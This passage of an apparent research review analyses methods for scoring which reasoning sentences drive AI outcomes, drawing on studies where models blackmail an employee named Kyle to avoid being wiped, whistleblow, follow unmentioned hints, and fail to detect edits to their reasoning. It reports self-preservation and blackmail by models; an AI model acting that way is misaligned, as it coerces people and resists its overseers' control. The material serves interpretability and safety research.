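The first formula gave similar scores to all types of sentence. The stricter one gave noticeably higher scores to sentences that formed a plan, but only about 0.001 to 0.003 to statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival". If two outcomes were equally likely, a score of 0.003 would mean a shift of about four percentage points. The self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements rationalise the blackmail more than they cause it.

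That conclusion applies to the sentences, not to the threat of being wiped. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, so the sentence may be redundant, like either "wonderful" in "a wonderful, wonderful film". To test whether the threat matters, an analyst would have to change the emails and regenerate the response. Macar and colleagues call the result suggestive, partly because a model's internal computation may not match its text.

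The high scores for planning sentences are also less informative than they look. Suppose removing a plan has no lasting effect and 60 of 100 rollouts still end in blackmail, but the model always restates the plan before blackmailing anyone. The stricter formula discards those 60 rollouts because they contain the plan. None of the remaining 40 ends in blackmail, so the plan gets a high score. Repeated resampling produces more rollouts without the plan, but a model that never writes a plan for blackmail is unlikely to blackmail anyone. The low scores for self-preservation are harder to dismiss, because discarding rollouts would more likely inflate a score than hide an effect.

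### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

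Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. A researcher who relied on handwritten edits could therefore wrongly conclude that the written reasoning hardly matters.

The immediate effects differ much less. Macar and colleagues classified what happened within 128 characters of each insertion, and the table shows the results. The last column comes from mathematics problems.

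| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Whistleblowing: plan changes | Mathematics: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones, so their weak effect on the outcome must arise later. The model may return to its old plan, or the new plan may be no better. After one handwritten question about whether this was the right approach, the model's reasoning moved from Kyle's passcode to the option of telling his colleagues about his behaviour. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones, although resampled ones had a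 slightly higher average effect on a five-point scale (3.84 against 3.49). Resampling may have less of an advantage when a correction doesn't depend much on context.

It is also unclear why the resampled sentences worked better. A language model's next token depends only on the text before it, so a handwritten sentence has exactly the same effect as an identical sampled one, and the difference must come from the words. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could apply to anything. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", followed a guess that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, so it expressed doubt and also rejected a particular plan.

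Resampled sentences can therefore differ from handwritten ones in more than how likely the model was to write them. Macar and colleagues had an agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. Fluency alone is thus unlikely to explain the difference, though specificity might. A better comparison would use handwritten sentences that address the current plan as directly as the resampled ones do.

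### Sentences the model nearly always writes

Some sentences have few on-policy alternatives. If 98 of 100 rollouts repeat the original sentence in other words, only two remain for estimating what happens without it. Getting 50 would take about 2,500 rollouts, and the stricter formula would then discard any of the 50 in which the idea returns. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this objection to scores based on different sentences. They also point out that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence makes an outcome more or less likely. If half the rollouts end in blackmail with a sentence present, the sentence scores 0.19 whether removing it raises that share to 80% or lowers it to 20%.

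They propose a score called advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of reaching the original final answer after a step, minus the probability just before the step:

A = Q − V

A positive advantage means the step made the answer more likely. In one geometry problem, two steps suggested looking for an error. The first had no effect, while the second, which questioned the coordinates of one point, raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

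Advantage needs no judgement about which sentences are similar, but it gives predictable steps scores near zero. Let q be the probability that the model writes this step or an equivalent one, and let Q_other be the chance of the original answer after any other step. Then V = q·Q + (1 − q)·Q_other, so

A = (1 − q) × (Q − Q_other)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for conditional replacement, which gave "hot" in "hot air balloons" almost no credit. With q = 0.98, Q = 0.9 and Q_other = 0.1, the step is nearly indispensable, but its advantage is only 0.016. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero, because a step the model was going to write anyway adds no information about the outcome. This is reasonable for finding the moments that decided an answer, but would mislead someone who wants to know which steps the answer depends on.

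Both scores also need many samples. Du and colleagues use 50 rollouts before a step and 50 after it, so the standard error of the difference can reach 10 percentage points. Because that equals their threshold for calling a step consequential, they combine estimates from neighbouring steps and look for lasting jumps. If each of the 80 responses in the blackmail study contained 100 sentences, sampling 100 times per sentence would require 800,000 rollouts.

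In another experiment, Macar and colleagues reduced the computation needed by pooling similar sentences. They had a model decide whether to interview a job applicant, generated 500 responses for each version of a résumé, resampled only once after each sentence, and grouped the sentences by meaning. With one résumé, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the share of "yes" decisions by 7.5 percentage points. Pooling makes such small effects measurable, but the score is an average over many responses and no longer explains a single decision.

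### What counts as a different sentence

The blackmail scores also depend on the test for whether two sentences mean the same thing. Macar and colleagues convert sentences into lists of numbers with a language model, measure how similar the lists are, and use the median similarity as the cutoff. This cutoff may not separate sentences that express different ideas from sentences that express the same idea in different words.

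If the cutoff is too strict, replacing "I will threaten to expose Kyle" with "I will warn Kyle that his secret could come out" may count as removing the threat when it is still there, which makes the score too low. If the cutoff is too loose, "I should not threaten Kyle" may count as a repeat of "I should threaten Kyle", because the two share most of their words. Resilience depends on the same cutoff, which determines whether an idea counts as having returned. Repeating the analysis with several cutoffs would show how much the rankings depend on the cutoff.

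### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Reasoning can also carry the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each question, they chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. There was usually no sudden jump at any one sentence.

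Du and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They asked a small model to judge moral dilemmas, with or without a cue suggesting an answer. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it.

The two results are compatible because the experiments hold different things fixed. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could determine the answer before the reasoning began, so their experiment measures what the reasoning adds to the hint. Macar and colleagues removed the hint but kept the written reasoning, so theirs measures how much of the hint's effect the reasoning can reproduce alone. Removing the hint also pairs the prompt with reasoning written for a different prompt, though the model did not immediately reject that reasoning.

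### Whether models detect the edits

If a model can tell that someone has edited its reasoning, it may respond to the edit itself as well as to the new content. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models from different developers. They edited half of the reasoning texts, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked whether it had. Accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were not significantly better than chance even when they had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, accuracy was at chance.

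The models did best when an edit was obviously out of place. When told that someone had inserted a step, they found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence was related to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy at detecting an edit fell below chance. The models were about as good at spotting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they detect oddities rather than recognise their own writing.

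Napa and colleagues could not test the leading closed models because their developers do not let outsiders insert reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that, when asked, some frontier models can detect text inserted into their earlier output better than chance, but they rarely mention it otherwise.

An edit can change a model's reasoning even if the model never identifies it as an edit. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a paragraph about slavery into one model's reasoning about a two-digit number problem. The model wrote that the paragraph was irrelevant to the problem and returned to the algebra, without suggesting that anyone had inserted it.
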